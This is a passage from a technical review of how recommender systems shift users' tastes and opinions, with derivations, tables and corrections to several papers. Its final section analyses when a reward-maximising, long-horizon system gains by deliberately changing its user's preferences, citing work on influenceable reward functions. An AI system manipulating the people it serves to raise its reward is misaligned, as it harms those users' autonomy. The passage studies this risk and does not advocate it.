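Two of the Facebook researchers later studied what a system should do about harmful content that it never recommends but that users can find elsewhere. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) proves that if users' tastes are fixed, adding a penalty for harm to the system's objective does not change the best policy, however large the penalty. The system can reduce harm only by keeping users from looking elsewhere, so it should show the items with the highest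 scores anyway. If users come to prefer what they consume, the penalty can change the best policy, because recommendations then also affect what users look for elsewhere. In simulations with action films, a policy that accounted for changing tastes reduced the chance of a harmful choice to 5.5%, from 7.1% under the best policy for fixed tastes, and raised the click rate from 78% to 81%.

In this model, the user's original tastes keep pulling the profile back, so the loop can settle. But the proof that there is only one resting profile requires very short feature vectors. With the simulations' settings, it covers only users whose original score for every item is below 0.0005 in absolute value, so they have practically no preferences. The condition limits the product of the lengths of the item vectors and the original profile. Shrinking the items and stretching the profile to match leaves that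 product unchanged, so this rescaling can't make the condition hold, although Chee and colleagues argue that it always can.

### One averaged equation

A system that learns from random reactions while the user also changes is hard to analyse step by step. *Stochastic approximation* is a method that replaces the random path with a smooth one. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *When Online Algorithms Influence the Environment*, apply it to a system that fits its profile to all past ratings and chooses items by the softmax rule. Their user moves towards every item shown:

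taste(t+1) = taste(t) + (ρ/t) · (item − taste(t))

This differs from biased assimilation, in which users move away from content they dislike. The constant ρ sets how fast the user changes relative to the system, whose steps also shrink like 1/t.

The shrinking steps make the averaging possible. With ρ = 1, each step around step 1,000,000 closes about a millionth of the distance between the taste and an item. Over the next 10,000 steps, the taste and the profile barely move, but the system shows 10,000 items. The luck of individual draws largely cancels out, leaving the average step. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the state can still travel any distance, while the sum of 1/t² is finite, so the luck that builds up after a late step becomes negligible. If the average step also varies smoothly with the state, and the state stays bounded, then the long-run behaviour follows a differential equation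 in which time runs like log t:

rate of change of taste = ρ · (average item shown − taste)

rate of change of profile = A · (taste − profile)

where the matrix A depends on which items the system has been showing. At a resting point, the profile equals the taste, and the taste equals the average of the items that the system shows to a user with that taste. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that at least one such point exists and that all of them lie within the range of the items, so the taste cannot grow without limit. The profile also matches the taste exactly, even though the algorithm wrongly assumes that the taste is fixed. A system's accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that it has left the user's tastes alone.

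They also prove that there is only one resting point if β is below 2/L, where L is the largest sum of squared scores that a profile of length 1 can give the items. With two items at +1 and −1, L is 2 and the threshold is β = 1. The resting points are the solutions of

y = tanh(β · y)

For β = 0.5, the only solution is y = 0. For β = 2, there are also solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96, where the system shows one of the items 98% of the time. In general, the loop may still have a single resting point when β is above the theorem's threshold. In one simulation with three items, the theorem guarantees a single resting point only up to β = 1, but users with different starting tastes still ended up in the same place at β = 7 and separated only at β = 8.

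Lankireddy and colleagues also claim that all of these resting points are stable, but their proof omits how the choice of items responds to a change in the profile. In the two-item example with β = 2, if a user's taste moves slightly from zero towards +1, the profile soon does the same. The average item shown then moves about twice as far, which pulls the taste further from zero. When we include the missing term, a resting point is attracting if β times the variance of the items shown is below 1 in every direction. At zero the variance is 1, so zero is attracting only for β below 1. At the resting point at 0.96, the variance is about 0.08, so that point is attracting and the user is locked in.

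More exploration (a smaller β) therefore prevents lock-in here, but it doesn't preserve the user's original taste. With β = 0.5, users who start near +1 or −1 all end up at zero. With purely random recommendations, the user's taste converges to the catalogue average.

The loop can take a very long time to settle. With β = 2 and ρ = 1, a small lean away from zero grows roughly like t^0.41, where t is the number of steps, so it takes about 260 times as many steps to become ten times as large. Growth is this slow because the model assumes that each item moves the user less than the one before. Lankireddy and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research that early experiences shape preferences most. If every item moved the user by the same amount, the theorem would no longer apply and the user's taste would keep fluctuating with each item shown.

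## How far do opinions move when the user keeps an anchor?

In most of the models so far, only the system's output influences the user. The news reader also has an *anchor*, a fixed prior conviction (the prejudice in the opening example) that limits how far the opinion can move. Rossi and colleagues took the idea from sociology, where Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen had used it to model how people influence one another. In the news model, articles replace the other people.

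### Two places to settle

The reader's update rule gives weight α to the anchor, β to the present opinion (the reader's memory) and γ to the latest article. Let ε be the chance that the site shows the side with the lower click rate. While the favourable side leads, the average article has position (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. At the long-run average, the next opinion equals the present one, so

long-run opinion = α · anchor + β · long-run opinion + γ · (1 − 2ε)

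We can then collect the opinion terms on the left. Since 1 − β = α + γ, this gives

long-run opinion = (α · anchor ± γ · (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

with a plus sign if the favourable side leads and a minus sign if the hostile side does. With the values from the opening example (α = γ = 0.15, an anchor of 0.30 and ε = 0.05), these are the familiar 0.60 and −0.30. Under random articles the second term vanishes, which leaves 0.15.

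Memory affects how fast the opinion changes but not its end point, which depends only on the ratio of γ to α. Each step multiplies the average distance from the end point by β. With β = 0.70, less than 3% of the distance remains after ten steps. With β = 0.97 and α = γ = 0.015, the end points are the same, but the reader needs about 117 steps to get equally close.

Rossi and colleagues call the distance from the random average the *opinion distortion*. Its size is

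distortion = γ · (1 − 2ε) / (α + γ)

or 0.45 here. The distortion is the same for every anchor, but the distance from the anchor itself is not. If the favourable side leads, a neutral reader moves by 0.45, a reader with an anchor of 0.30 moves by 0.30, and one with an anchor of 0.90 doesn't move at all. A reader with an anchor of 1 even becomes slightly milder, at 0.95.

In most of their simulations, Rossi and colleagues found that opinions ended up more extreme than the anchor. They measured extremity by absolute value, so a reader who goes from 0.30 to −0.30 counts as no more extreme, despite having changed sides.

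No policy can push this reader's opinion above 0.65 or below −0.35, the values it would approach if every article took the same side. How tight such limits are depends on α, the strength of the anchor's pull. An experiment with a single article could estimate γ, but α is hard to measure because the anchor's pull shows only over many steps. With γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, the distortion is 0.45 for α = 0.15 and 0.84 for α = 0.01.

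### How early clicks pick a side

A side can keep its lead only if it keeps earning the higher click rate. Under the reader's click rule, the chance of a click on a favourable article minus the chance for a hostile one is simply the opinion. The favourable side can therefore lead for good only if the long-run opinion under its lead is positive, and the hostile side only if its own is negative. Both outcomes are possible when

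−(γ/α) · (1 − 2ε) < anchor < (γ/α) · (1 − 2ε)

For the reader in the example, the limits are ±0.9, so an anchor of 0.30 is well inside them. With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, the limits shrink to ±0.45. Rossi and colleagues checked this second case over a range of anchors, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each, and the split between the two outcomes closely matched the predicted limits.

Within the limits, the outcome depends on chance, and the first few clicks matter most. The site opens with one article from each side. For the reader with an anchor of 0.30, the favourable side is then ahead with probability 41% and the hostile side with probability 13%. Otherwise the two are tied, and the site picks the next article by coin toss. From then on, the loop favours whichever side is ahead.

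An early lead is easily reversed because the trailing side has been shown only a few times. Suppose the hostile side leads and the reader's opinion averages −0.30, so that the reader clicks on 65% of hostile articles and 35% of favourable ones. After 100 steps, the favourable side has been shown only about five times, and a few lucky clicks could put it ahead. After 1,000 steps, it has been shown about 50 times and its click rate has a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points, so luck is very unlikely to close the 30-point gap.

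The site's memory of past clicks does more to keep the reader on one side than the reader's own memory does. Three hostile articles in a row would take the opinion from 0.65 to just below zero. But after a long run, they would barely change the site's click rates, so the site would go back to showing favourable articles and the opinion would recover. If the site counted only recent clicks, the lead in click rates could easily reverse, and the reader could switch sides again and again.

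The formulas for the long-run opinion assume that the same side leads at every step after the first two articles. They are exact for a site that permanently commits to one side, but Rossi and colleagues don't prove that one side eventually keeps the lead under the real policy. Their derivation also ignores a small selection effect, because runs in which a side has kept its lead are not a random sample of opinions. This effect fades as changes of lead become rare, and the simulated averages are close to the predicted values.

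How likely each of the two outcomes is depends on the anchor and the weights. Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations of weights with 1,000 runs each. With a neutral anchor, each outcome occurred in about half of the runs. With an anchor of 0.33, the favourable outcome occurred in between half and all of the runs, and it was more common when α was large compared with γ.

### Clicks against distortion

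The click rate in the long run is

click rate = ½ + ½ · (1 − 2ε) · (opinion in the direction of the leading side)

This gives 77% for the reader at 0.60 and 63.5% for the reader at −0.30, compared with 50% for random articles. The table shows, for the same reader, that a larger ε lowers both the distortion and the click rate.

| Chance of showing the trailing side (ε) | Opinion, favourable side leads | Click rate | Opinion, hostile side leads | Click rate |
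|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 81% | −0.34 | 67% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 72% | −0.25 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 57% | −0.05 | 51% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 52.5% | cannot last | – |
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% | – | – |

At ε = 35%, the hostile outcome is no longer possible, and the favourable outcome leaves the reader exactly at the anchor of 0.30. The site then gets 54.5% of clicks, so it loses most of its gain from personalisation.

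Clicks fall faster than distortion. Raising ε from 5% to 10% cuts the distortion by 11%, from 0.45 to 0.40. It cuts the gain in clicks over random articles by 19% if the favourable side leads and by 26% if the hostile side does. The reason is that the gain contains the square of the distortion. If D is the distortion, counted as negative when the hostile side leads, then

gain in click rate = ½ · (α/γ) · anchor · D + ½ · ((α + γ)/γ) · D²

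Rossi and colleagues point out that ε doesn't appear in this relation. Changing the amount of randomness moves the site along the curve, but the curve itself depends on the user.

It also depends on how strongly the user prefers agreeable headlines. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* uses a click rule with an adjustable confirmation bias b. Leaving out a general tendency to react positively or negatively, the chance of a positive reaction is

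(1 + s)^b / ((1 + s)^b + (1 − s)^b)

where s measures the match between user and item. With b = 1 and s equal to opinion times article, this is exactly the news reader's rule. With b = 2, the reader at 0.60 would click on about 90% of articles instead of 77%, with no change in the long-run opinion, because clicks don't enter the update rule. A high click rate is therefore a poor measure of distortion unless the user's click rule is known.

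### What if the site had milder articles?

The news site has only two kinds of article, so the best match for a reader at 0.60 is an article at 1. Suppose instead that it could match the reader's present opinion exactly. The update rule would become

opinion(t+1) = α · anchor + (1 − α) · opinion(t)

and the opinion would return to the anchor. In this model, agreement alone doesn't distort an opinion. The distortion comes from articles that are more extreme than the reader.

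*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) keeps the same update rule but allows articles of any position. Users in this model respond better to articles closer to their opinion. An exact match therefore earns the site the largest possible reward and causes no lasting distortion, so there is no trade-off between clicks and distortion. In the news model, a favourable reader always clicks more on a more extreme favourable article. The trade-off thus depends on whether users engage more with closer articles or with more extreme ones.

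The site in their model doesn't know the user's opinion, however. It repeats the article that has earned the best reaction so far and tries a random new one at regular intervals. If it never explores after the first step, it repeats the first random article forever, and the opinion settles at

(α · anchor + γ · first article) / (α + γ)

When α = γ, the user's opinion ends up halfway between the anchor and the first article, so a user with an anchor of 0.30 whose first article is at −0.50 ends up at −0.10. If the site explores occasionally, a new article replaces the old one when it is closer to the user's current opinion. The number of possible paths doubles with each exploration, so Lanzetti and colleagues derive exact results only for sites that explore once or at every step.

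They also show why surveys of a whole population can miss such shifts. Suppose users' anchors and first articles follow the same bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With α = γ, the typical user moves by about 0.71σ, while the population's average opinion stays at zero and the spread of opinions shrinks to 0.71σ. As α approaches zero, the typical shift rises to 1.41σ, but the distribution of opinions ends up as it began, so polls taken before and after would show no change even though nearly everyone had moved.

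Simulations by Davidson and Ye are consistent with the idea that extreme articles cause the distortion. The simulations have many users, who watch, like and dislike short videos. Opinions changed little when the videos covered many positions. When they covered only a few, adding neutral videos reduced polarisation. Populations that started neutral were easier to polarise than those already divided, much as a neutral news reader moves further from the anchor than one with a strong view.

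### Headlines that readers skip

Rossi and colleagues assume that headlines influence users even when they don't click on them. They defend this assumption as cautious, arguing that the bias could only be stronger if only the articles users read could influence them. Whether that is right depends on what happens to a user's opinion when they skip an article.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, propose a rule for this case. A clicked article has the usual effect. After a skipped one, the anchor and the present opinion share the full weight:

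opinion(t+1) = (α · anchor + β · opinion(t)) / (α + β)

The next table shows the news loop under this rule and under a simpler one, in which a skipped article leaves the opinion unchanged. The weights are the same reader's, although Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that α is at least as large as β. In the last two rows, the figures for the two personalised cases are approximate.

| Effect of a skipped article | Random articles | Favourable side leads | Hostile side leads |
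|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a clicked one | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Anchor pulls the opinion back | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.1 |

Both end points are slightly more extreme if skipped articles have no effect, as Rossi and colleagues expected, and milder if the anchor instead pulls the opinion back. Under either rule, random articles leave the reader's average opinion at the anchor, because the reader clicks on more favourable than hostile articles, which exactly cancels the moderating effect of an even mix.

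Mollabagher and Naghizadeh focus mainly on users who notice that their opinion is changing and react. Such a user starts with a fixed chance of clicking and divides it by a constant, say 2, whenever the opinion is further than a set tolerance from the anchor. If the recommended content is far enough from the anchor, the chance of clicking tends to zero, and a user without social contacts then spends nearly all of the time close to the anchor. This user escapes lock-in by clicking less and less, so the platform loses clicks and the user gives up content that was enjoyable or useful. The chance of clicking never recovers, even after the opinion has returned to the anchor.

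### Without the anchor

If α is zero, the news reader's long-run opinion is 1 − 2ε or its negative, whatever the reader thought at first. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses an even simpler version of this case. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and the site shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each opinion moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the content, so it ends up at 0 or 1. Users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 therefore finish at opposite ends of the scale.

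Replacing some content with random content keeps opinions away from the extremes, though not always by much. If 20% is random, a user whose opinion stays above 0.5 still averages 0.9 in the long run. In simulations with 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that a ranking could do better than random selection by choosing items that offer a different viewpoint but otherwise suit the user. They also caution that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them, which none of these click rules allow for.

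The model in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* has no anchor either. A positive reaction to an item moves the user's tastes towards it, and a negative reaction moves them away. The paper proves that recommendations become less varied over time and gives a sufficient condition for tastes to converge. That condition can't be right for a single user who tends to react positively, because every step of the paper's simplified update moves the user's tastes further from the fixed point, as positive feedback does in the one-line model.

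### A controller that rewards engagement

The news site reacts to click counts and has no plan. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a system that knows the user's opinion and chooses content to minimise a total cost over an unlimited future. Their model covers many users and topics. For one user and one topic, the opinion x changes continuously at the rate

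a · (anchor − x) + (u − x)

where u is the position of the content and a is the strength of the anchor. The cost at each moment is

−E · x · u + P · x² + D · (x − anchor)² + F · u²

The first term rewards engagement, measured as opinion times content. The others penalise extreme opinions, departures from the anchor and extreme content.

Whether opinions stay stable depends on the size of E. For a given opinion, the most profitable content is u = E · x / (2F), which earns a net reward of E² · x² / (4F). The penalties on the opinion outweigh this reward if

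P + D > E² / (4F)

Mariano and Frasca (2026) show in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* that when this condition holds, there is a single best resting point, and the optimal controller brings the opinion to it from any start. The two-sided lock-in of the news model can't occur, because this controller doesn't have to estimate the user's opinion from a few early clicks.

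Take a = 1, F = 1 and P = D = ½, so that the condition holds for E below 2. Minimising the cost over all resting points gives a long-run opinion of anchor · (5 − E) / (10 − 4E). For an anchor of 0.30:

| Engagement weight E | Long-run opinion | Content shown there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.8 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 2.4 | 1.95 | 3.60 |
| above 2.5 | no limit | no limit |

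For E between 2 and 2.5, the condition fails but the opinion can still settle, possibly far from the anchor. The condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. Above 2.5, the gain from holding an opinion at an extreme value exceeds the penalty. Doubling the opinion and the content roughly quadruples the net gain, so the controller can always increase it by pushing the opinion further.

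At the borderline there may be no optimal policy. With an anchor of zero and E = 2.5, the controller improves its score by letting the opinion fade more slowly, but it loses the whole gain if it never lets the opinion fade. Mariano and Frasca (2026) work out such a case in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. It replaces an incorrect example in the conference version, where one of the two topics has E = 6, F = 1 and P + D = 8. With those values, if the content is always three times as extreme as the opinion, the opinion grows without limit and the cost is negative at every moment. The best achievable cost is therefore minus infinity, not a finite value as the conference version states.

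If P + D is raised to 9 in that example, content three times as extreme as the opinion has a net payoff of zero, and any other content has a negative one. The optimal controller therefore keeps showing content three times as extreme, and the opinion still grows without limit. Mariano and Frasca give a two-topic version and describe the optimal input as zero. Their input is a shifted variable that measures departures from the content with the highest payoff, so at zero the system is still showing that content, which drives the opinion's growth.

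The same paper adds a penalty M · (u − x)² for content far from the user's opinion. With the weights in the table, the limit in the sufficient condition stays at E = 2, but the point at which growth becomes unlimited rises from 2.5 to 2.5 + M/2. Showing content close to the user's opinion therefore helps stabilise that opinion here too.

Opinions in these models can also grow without limit only if there is no limit to how extreme the content can be. If no content is more extreme than 1, a user with an anchor of 0.30 and a = 1 can't be pushed past 0.65, the same ceiling as for the news reader. A controller with too large an engagement weight would then hold the opinion near that ceiling.

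## Where do preferences end up when people come to like what they are shown?

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern model a user who, unlike the news reader, has no anchor. The user's taste moves towards items they already like and away from items they dislike, a tendency called *biased assimilation*. How much they currently like or dislike an item also determines how far their taste moves.

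### Taste as a direction

The model represents the user's taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1 in a space of d features. The user's *affinity* for an item is p·q, which for such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The affinity is also the rating that the user gives, apart from random noise. After seeing item q, the user has the taste

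p(t+1) = p(t) + η · affinity · q, rescaled to length 1

where η is the user's sensitivity. The rule comes from Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* to study campaigns that reach a whole population at once. They justify the fixed length as a "budget of importance": someone who comes to care more about one topic has less left for the others. A taste can therefore change direction, but it can't get stronger or weaker overall.

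An item and its exact opposite have the same effect, because reversing the item q also reverses the sign of the user's affinity for it, and the two changes cancel. An advertisement that annoys a user pushes them towards its opposite as strongly as an advertisement for the opposite would. Hązła and colleagues defend this by citing an experiment in which social media users who saw opposing views became more polarised. They acknowledge other research in which such exposure reduced polarisation.

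### One item, shown again and again

The effect of repeating one item is easy to work out. Split the taste into a part along the item and a part across it. Each showing multiplies the part along the item by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone, and the rescaling then shrinks both equally. The ratio of the two parts is the tangent of the angle between taste and item, so

tan(angle after t showings) = tan(starting angle) / (1 + η)^t

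In terms of affinity, this is

1/affinity(t)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/affinity(0)² − 1)

The paper's proposition gives the exponent as −t, but its proof gives −2t. Using −t would double the time needed. The table shows how preferences change for a user with η = 0.1 who barely likes the item at first.

| Showings | Angle between taste and item | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84° | 0.10 |
| 12 | 72° | 0.30 |
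| 24 | 45° | 0.70 |
| 36 | 18° | 0.95 |
| 48 | 6° | 0.995 |

While the affinity is small, each showing multiplies it by about 1.1, as in the one-line model with k = 0.1. Once the user's taste is close to the item, each showing shrinks the angle between them by about 9%. The item is therefore an attracting fixed point. Its opposite is one too, and a user who starts with an affinity of −0.1 approaches it as fast as a user who starts at 0.1 approaches the item. A taste exactly at right angles to the item doesn't move, but any small departure from that position grows.

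In this model, showing a disliked item only deepens the dislike, so direct persuasion is impossible. A system can still lead the user to like the item by first showing one that lies between it and the user's taste. If the target is 120 degrees from the user's taste, the affinity starts at −0.5. Twelve showings of an item halfway between them turn the taste 31 degrees toward the target, and the user then slightly likes it. Hązła and colleagues think much real persuasion works this way, by likening a new thing to something the listener already approves of.

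### Any liked item will do

A system that wants high ratings has an easy task with such a user. Its *regret* is the total shortfall of the ratings from their maximum of 1. Once the taste is near the item, each showing divides the shortfall by about (1 + η)², so the sum stays finite however long the system runs. The proof by Dean and Morgenstern gives the bound

regret ≤ (1 + η)² / (η² + 2η) · (1/affinity(0)² − 1)

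For the user in the table, the bound is about 570, but the shortfalls add up to only about 18. An item with a starting affinity of 0.9 would have a regret of about 0.6. Over 1,000 showings, the average rating is 0.98 for the item that the user barely liked at first and over 0.999 for the item that started at 0.9. High ratings are therefore no evidence that the system found the user's taste, because any item less than 90 degrees from that taste would eventually get them.

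The system doesn't need prior data on which items the user likes. If the catalogue contains an item and its opposite, the system can show one of them for a while, add up the noisy ratings, and then keep that item if the total is positive or switch to the opposite if not. Dean and Morgenstern set the number of test showings at σ² · log(T) / a², where σ measures the noise, T is the total number of showings and a is the size of the starting affinity. The procedure's regret then grows only logarithmically with T. With σ = 0.5, T = 10,000 and a = 0.1, the test takes about 230 showings. The first 24 move the affinity to 0.70 or −0.70, so by the end of the test the user's taste nearly matches one of the two items.

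If each user gets the item closest to their taste, the tastes of all users who get the same item collapse onto that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. With a catalogue of ten items, a thousand users would end up with at most ten different tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) also finds that when a system explores little, users form groups around particular items, and each group prefers the item that the system recommends to it most aggressively.

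Without personalisation, users' tastes split into two opposite groups. If everyone sees the same item repeatedly, each user's taste converges to that item or its opposite. Hązła and colleagues prove a similar result when all users see the same random sequence of items, with every direction equally likely. The tastes keep moving with each new item, but the angle between any two users' tastes tends to 0 or 180 degrees. The average change in this angle from one item to the next is zero, and the angle can stop fluctuating only at those two values. Two users who start 60 degrees apart therefore end up opposed with probability 60/180, or one third. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) prove in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* that people who influence one another by the same rule also split into two opposite groups, whatever the number of topics.

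The result for random items also applies to a single user. In the long run, two different starting tastes almost surely lead to the same taste or to exact opposites if the sequence of items is the same, so the starting taste determines only which of the two opposite directions the user takes.

### Holding a taste still

Because high ratings are so easy to get, Dean and Morgenstern propose another goal: keeping the user's taste where it started. They score each step by the cosine of the angle between the user's current and initial tastes, and define regret as the sum of the scores' shortfalls from 1. *Constructive Alignment* gives a looser alternative that lets preferences change but limits how far they can move, within a given period, from the path they would have taken under a baseline policy.

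Showing an item identical to the user's initial taste would keep that taste unchanged, but the catalogue may not contain one. Repeating the closest item instead fails because the taste moves all the way to it. If that item is 30 degrees away, the shortfall approaches 1 − cos 30° = 0.13 per showing and stays there, so the regret grows in proportion to time.

A random mix of items can do better. In two dimensions, the system can show two items, each half the time, with one at an angle θ to the left of the initial taste and the other at θ to the right. Their sideways pulls cancel on average. Before rescaling, the average update multiplies the part of the taste along its initial direction by 1 + η · cos²θ and the perpendicular part by 1 + η · sin²θ. The direction with the larger factor is the mix's *dominant direction*, and the taste drifts towards it.

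| Angle of the items on either side | cos²θ (along the initial taste) | sin²θ (across it) | Dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | The initial taste |
| 40° | 0.59 | 0.41 | The initial taste |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 50° | 0.41 | 0.59 | At right angles to the initial taste |

When two items lie 50 degrees to either side of the user's initial taste, any small lean toward one of them tends to grow until the taste is at right angles to where it began. The user's affinity starts at 0.64 for both items and ends at 0.77 for one and −0.77 for the other.

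At exactly 45 degrees, the two items are at right angles to each other. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2021) studies such items. If η is constant, the taste depends only on how many more times one item has appeared than the other, and this difference is a random walk. With η = 0.1, the taste has about an 80% probability of being within 6 degrees of one of the items after 10,000 showings. But the counts become equal infinitely often, and each time the taste returns exactly to its starting point. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that users who all see such a sequence polarise only in a weak sense. At any late moment their tastes are very probably almost aligned or almost opposed, but they keep leaving this state.

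The two items can be at different distances from the initial taste, as long as they lie on either side of it, less than 90 degrees apart, and the nearer one appears more often. If one item is 20 degrees away and the other is 40, the nearer one should appear about 61% of the time. With more features, the initial taste has to be a positively weighted sum of the items in the mix, after reversing any that the user dislikes, and items far from the taste can't have too much of the weight. Dean and Morgenstern show that a standard optimisation program can check whether a suitable mix exists and find the one whose dominant direction stands out most.

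Their guarantee needs further conditions. The taste must start within 45 degrees of the dominant direction, and no two items in the mix may be more than 90 degrees apart. The user's sensitivity must also fall over time as η/(t + s), with η and s large enough. If the dominant direction is exactly the initial taste, then with high probability

regret ≤ 4e² · (s + 2) · (1 + log((T + s)/s))

This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of showings T. If the dominant direction is slightly wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to T.

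The theorem's constants are very large. For the two items at 30 degrees, it requires η to be at least 16. With the paper's constant of 175 and a 95% guarantee, s has to be about 320 million. The bound is then tighter than the trivial limit of 1 per showing only after about 60 billion showings. At the start, such a user's sensitivity is about 0.00000005, so what the system shows would hardly change their preferences. The logarithmic bound is therefore little help in judging how well the method works over a realistic number of showings.

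If a user's sensitivity is constant, their taste never settles. With η = 0.1 and the items at 30 degrees, each showing turns the taste by about 2 degrees, and the taste fluctuates around its initial direction with a standard deviation of about 7 degrees. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 degrees. Showing the two items strictly in turn keeps the taste closer to its initial direction than a random mix does, within about 2.3 degrees when η = 0.1.

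The limit of 45 degrees applies only to mixes that ignore the user's current taste. A system that could see that taste could also use the items at 50 degrees. Whenever the taste leaned to one side, the system would show the item on the other side, which the user still likes, to pull it back.

Keeping a taste still lowers ratings. The mix of items at 30 degrees gets an average rating of about 0.87 for as long as it runs, whereas either item alone would soon get nearly 1. A system that maximises ratings would therefore not choose the mix.

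The method also relies on a catalogue that doesn't change. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) let creators adapt their work to the users who see it. They prove that if creators adapt slowly enough and each has some chance of reaching every user, users and creators almost always end up in at most two opposite clusters. Showing each user only the few closest creators can preserve more variety. The theorem assumes that every item the user likes or dislikes has some minimum effect, so it doesn't strictly cover the rule of Hązła and colleagues, in which the effect vanishes as the affinity approaches zero.

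### Measuring a taste changes it

A system needs an estimate of a user's taste to keep that taste from changing, but every item that could reveal the taste also changes it. For the user who starts with an affinity of 0.1 and gives ratings with a noise of 0.5, averaging 25 ratings would reduce the error to about 0.1 if the taste were fixed. But by the 25th rating, the affinity has risen to 0.70.

Without noise, a system that knows the user's sensitivity can work backwards. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown span all d features, the ratings distinguish the initial taste from all others nearby. In fact, they distinguish it from every other taste. The rescaling after each showing divides the taste by

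√(1 + (2η + η²) · rating²)

which depends only on the rating. The system can therefore undo the rescaling, which turns each rating into a linear equation for the initial taste. With d independent equations, there is only one solution.

Dean and Morgenstern leave the noisy case open. Later work handles noise under a different update rule, in which a hidden user state fades on its own and each recommendation shifts it. The rating is still a product of state and item. In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) study a system that must estimate how its recommendations affect this state. It makes random recommendations for H steps, estimates their effects on later ratings, and then commits to the sequence that should give the highest total rating. Over T steps in total, the random phase loses up to about H in ratings, and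 errors in the estimates lose about T/√H afterwards. The two losses balance when H is about T^(2/3), so the total loss, or regret, grows at most like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

This bound is much weaker than the constant or logarithmic ones for maximising ratings on the sphere. In that setting, repeating an item raises its ratings even if the system has almost no information about the user. When the effect of each recommendation fades, the system has to keep choosing well, and finding the best sequence is computationally hard even when the update rule is fully known.

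In *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026) assume that the system has the update rule but must estimate the state. In classical linear control problems, the best controller can treat its estimate of the state as exact, a result known as the *separation principle*. The principle fails here because the choice of output also affects how much the next reaction reveals about the state. The sphere model has the same difficulty. Two users whose tastes lie 30 degrees to the left and right of an item give it the same rating, and their ratings stay equal however often the system repeats the item. The system could distinguish the two tastes only by showing a different item.

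The 2026 paper's controller plans using both its estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate, so it may choose an output that is worse now but more informative. Under favourable settings, it beat controllers that ignored the uncertainty in simulations of two artificial systems, neither of them a recommender. The tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) lists open problems in learning a system's behaviour while controlling it, and includes users with changing preferences among its examples of such systems.

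## Does a system that plans ahead shift its user more?

The news site in the opening example shifts its reader's opinion without planning ahead. This drift is a side effect, because the site would follow the same rule even if headlines didn't affect that opinion. But if the user would react better after changing, a long-horizon policy may score higher by giving up some good reactions now to bring about the change.

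### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user averages 0.6 clicks per step with their current taste and would average 0.9 after a change in taste. The change takes two steps, during which the user averages only 0.3 clicks per step. Over H steps, the system gets 0.6 · H clicks if it leaves the user's taste alone and 0.6 + 0.9 · (H − 2) if it changes it.

| Steps (H) | Leave the user alone | Change the user |
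|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.8 |

A policy that maximises the total over more than four steps changes the user. A myopic policy compares 0.6 with 0.3 and never starts. In general, if the change takes n steps at c clicks each and raises the yield from a to b, it pays when

H > n · (b − c) / (b − a)

The threshold depends strongly on the size of the gain. If the changed user yielded 0.65 instead of 0.9, the change would increase total reward only beyond 14 steps. Many systems have no fixed end but multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With the original yield of 0.9, the change then increases total discounted reward if γ is above about 0.71, and engineers often set γ at 0.99 or higher.

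In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back after changing from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy can get without it, then every policy that maximises total reward over a long enough horizon will change the user's preferences.

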